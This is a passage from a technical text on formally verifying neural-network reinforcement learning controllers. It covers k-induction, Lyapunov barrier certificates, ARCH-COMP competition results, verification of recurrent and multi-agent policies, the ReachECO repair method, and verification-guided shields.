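### k-induction

k-induction does not follow the system from its start. To prove that a system keeps returning to good states, a verifier searches for k consecutive states, beginning anywhere, none of which is good. If there is no such sequence, the system can never go k steps without reaching a good state.

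In the example, suppose a state is good if d ≤ 0.3. For k = 3 the verifier finds the sequence 1, 0.6, 0.4. For k = 4 it finds no sequence, because the next distance is 0.3, and the absence of a sequence proves the property. The sequence found at k = 3 shows only that k was too small, not that the property is false. In other systems, a sequence like this may begin in a state that the system never reaches. Bounded model checking can refute a property by searching for failures within k steps of a real starting state.

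In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) alternate between the two methods, raising k each time. They tested this approach on Aurora, a policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Its input is a record of the last ten measurements, so consecutive inputs share nine of them, and the verifier can leave the new one almost unconstrained. They proved in a few seconds, with k = 2, that Aurora eventually speeds up if network conditions stay excellent. Proving that it eventually slows down if conditions stay poor required k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Each extra step adds another copy of the neural network, and Aurora's has only 48 hidden units.

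Choosing the right property can be as hard as proving it. A docking spacecraft may have to turn around first, so its distance to the target does not always fall. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) therefore proved that either the distance or the speed decreases within k steps. Speed cannot fall forever, so the craft must eventually move toward the target. They split the state space into 71 regions and proved the property in all of them, with k up to 12. To show that the craft docks, they would also need to prove that it keeps getting closer once it has started, which they left for later work.

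Even this partial result required a different policy. They cut the hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, replaced tanh with ReLU, rewrote the reward, and trained from starting positions within 5 m instead of 150 m. With the original network, many regions had counterexamples for every k they tried. They also tried several kinds of reachability analysis, but none worked.

### Certificates

A certificate replaces the analysis of whole trajectories with conditions on a single step. The barrier certificate described earlier handles safety. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a function V that also shows that the system reaches its goal. For some α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy

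V(x) ≤ β at every starting state

V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε wherever V(x) ≤ β and x is not a goal state

V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state

where x′ is the state that follows x. A run starts with V at or below β, and V falls at every step, so it cannot climb to α and the run cannot become unsafe. If V also has a lower limit, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the run must reach the goal.

For the robot in front of the wall, let the goal be d ≤ 0.3 and let the unsafe states be d ≤ 0. Set V = d when d is positive and V = 2 otherwise, with β = 1 and α = 2. Outside the goal, V falls by 0.5d − 0.1 per step, which is at least 0.05. The robot therefore reaches the goal within 14 steps without a collision. (It really takes at most three.)

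The second condition exempts goal states, so the certificate does not cover what happens after the robot reaches the goal. Showing that the robot cannot then leave the goal and crash would need another proof.

For most policies nobody can write down a formula for V, so Mandal and colleagues train a second network to compute it. They fix its value in advance on the goal and unsafe states, as the example does for d ≤ 0, so the third condition holds automatically. A standard verifier can then check the second condition as a property of one large function that combines the policy, the dynamics and V. They used this method to prove that a docking controller reaches its target and respects a speed limit that depends on distance. If the search doesn't find a valid V, the policy may still be safe.

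### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, includes a category for systems with neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools tried 12 benchmarks, some with several instances. Counting the results that Sasaki and colleagues list gives:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
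| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The tools did not all submit the same instances, so the low number of undecided cases partly reflects what each team chose to enter. A "proved" result may also cover less than the benchmark specifies. CORA's proof for balancing a pole on a cart covers a starting box with sides 40 percent of their original length, which is 2.6 percent of the original volume. The full version is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so small errors in the bounds build up over the 500 decisions in a ten-second run.

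These systems are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs per controller. The tools solved nearly the same instances as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. Spacecraft docking remains unsolved at its full size, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear speed limit. CORA's computed set of positions grew out of control within the 40 seconds, although the simulated runs looked stable.

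The training method had a large effect on how hard a controller was to verify in one benchmark, where a robot has to drive around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds for the first and 22 seconds for the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. This compares two networks on one task, but it agrees with the finding that certified training makes later proofs easier.

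The outcome also depends on the model of the environment. In an aircraft benchmark, the network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow the advice more or less strongly. For one initial rate of descent, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always responds moderately, and unsafe if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted response. On a pendulum, three tools proved that the controller works when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails.

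A closed-loop proof can be wrong about the real system in a way that a step-wise proof cannot, because a step-wise proof does not cover the environment. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems face disturbances and change over time. One remedy is to include a range of disturbances in the model, but this makes the reachable sets larger and the proof harder.

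### Policies with memory and teams of policies

A recurrent policy's decision depends on a hidden state as well as the current observation. A verifier therefore needs to check whether any hidden state that a real history could produce leads to a forbidden action. Nobody has a good way to describe the set of reachable hidden states. If a verifier uses a box of hidden states instead, it includes many that no history produces and may return counterexamples that can never happen. The verifier can also unroll the network for a fixed number of steps, but then the proof doesn't cover longer histories. Marzari and colleagues add that methods with an explicit model of the environment scale poorly as the hidden state or the horizon grows.

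Transformers process a history of varying length using attention, which relies on the softmax function. Softmax is not piecewise linear, so exact methods for ReLU networks do not apply directly. Some bounding tools support transformers, but according to Marzari and colleagues, it is difficult to scale existing abstractions and to capture the history faithfully with them.

For a team of cooperating agents, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as at least one agent breaking its local property, so a developer can verify the agents separately and in parallel. This definition misses failures that arise only from the agents' combined actions. For example, two robots facing the same empty space may each correctly see a clear path, drive forward and collide, without either breaking its rule about nearby obstacles. Verifying the agents together avoids this problem, but the number of joint states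 and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Marzari and colleagues list when separate checks are enough as an open question.

### When the check fails

A developer who has trained many policies can look for one that passes. Of the 780 policies that Amir and colleagues verified, 28 satisfied all three collision properties: 24 trained with PPO, four with Reinforce and none with DDQN. Only two of the 28, both trained with PPO, also satisfied the three loop properties. Choosing between them was easy because one needed twice as much clearance as the other before it would drive forward.

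At that rate, and if the policies were independent, a developer would have to train about 90 policies with PPO for an even chance of finding one that passes. This is practical for a network with 32 hidden units, but not for a policy that takes a week to train. The rate comes from policies trained without a verification signal, so the methods in the earlier sections may improve it.

Repair changes the policy only where it fails. The difficulty is that the last action before a crash is often not the one to change, as the braking example showed. ReachECO, the repair method that Kresse and colleagues developed, deals with this by working backward:

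1. Compute the reachable states step by step until an action could lead to an unsafe state.
2. Search for another action that avoids it.
3. If there is none, go back one step and search for an action that stays safe for one step longer. Repeat as needed.
4. Choose one action for each region so that all the repairs hold together.
5. Resume the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

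If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, that controller comes with a proof for the given model. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

The method requires policies that divide the state space into cells and take a single action in each, as Trainify's do. Kresse and colleagues use controllers built from small lookup tables, so a repair changes the chosen cells exactly and leaves the others alone. They tested it on three tasks:

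| Task | Controllers | Certified after repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance from the car ahead | 5 | 5 | 12.6% on average | 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 min |
| Driving around obstacles | 1 | 1 | 39 | 42 s |

In the first task, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repairs made the cars safe without lowering their performance. Fine-tuning similar controllers on the failures also led to a proof, but it changed about 97 percent of the cells and required knowing in advance the states from which a crash is unavoidable. For the docking task, Kresse and colleagues certified their controllers over more than 850 steps, from a larger starting region than the ARCH-COMP benchmark uses. These controllers are easier to analyse than the benchmark's tanh network, which is still unverified.

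The obstacle task shows that a failed proof can be hard to interpret. The original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. Some of the 39 cells lie in regions that the simulated runs almost never reached. These cells may contain rare real failures, or the bounds may have been too loose there. The repair was small enough here that the developer does not need to know which explanation is correct.

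The main limits are that ReachECO needs a model of the dynamics and that all three tasks have few state variables. A developer with an ordinary ReLU policy would first have to train a controller of the right kind.

A shield leaves the policy itself unchanged. The conventional version described earlier checks every step, although in Particle World, a simple navigation task, it changed at most 11 percent of the actions. Corsi and colleagues use verification to switch it off where it is not needed. ε-ProVe first divides the inputs into regions that look safe and regions that do not, and a complete verifier then confirms the safe ones. The shield runs only in the rest. The result for five policies in each of two tasks was:

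| Task | Time with shield active | Slowdown, full shield | Slowdown, guided shield | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40× | 13–22× | 41–65% |
| Mapless navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 21–71% |

The verification took about two hours per policy in Particle World, and a developer has to do it only once. The savings were larger in mapless navigation, but the unshielded regions there are only probably safe, because Corsi and colleagues skipped the complete verifier to save time. The slowdowns are relative to a very small network, which makes its decisions quickly. A 13-fold increase in decision time may not matter for a robot that decides ten times a second, but it might for a system with a tight time limit.

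A shield also needs a safe action to switch to. If it enforces only the rule "brake within 0.2", it will let the fast robot reach that distance at full speed, and the robot will still hit the wall.
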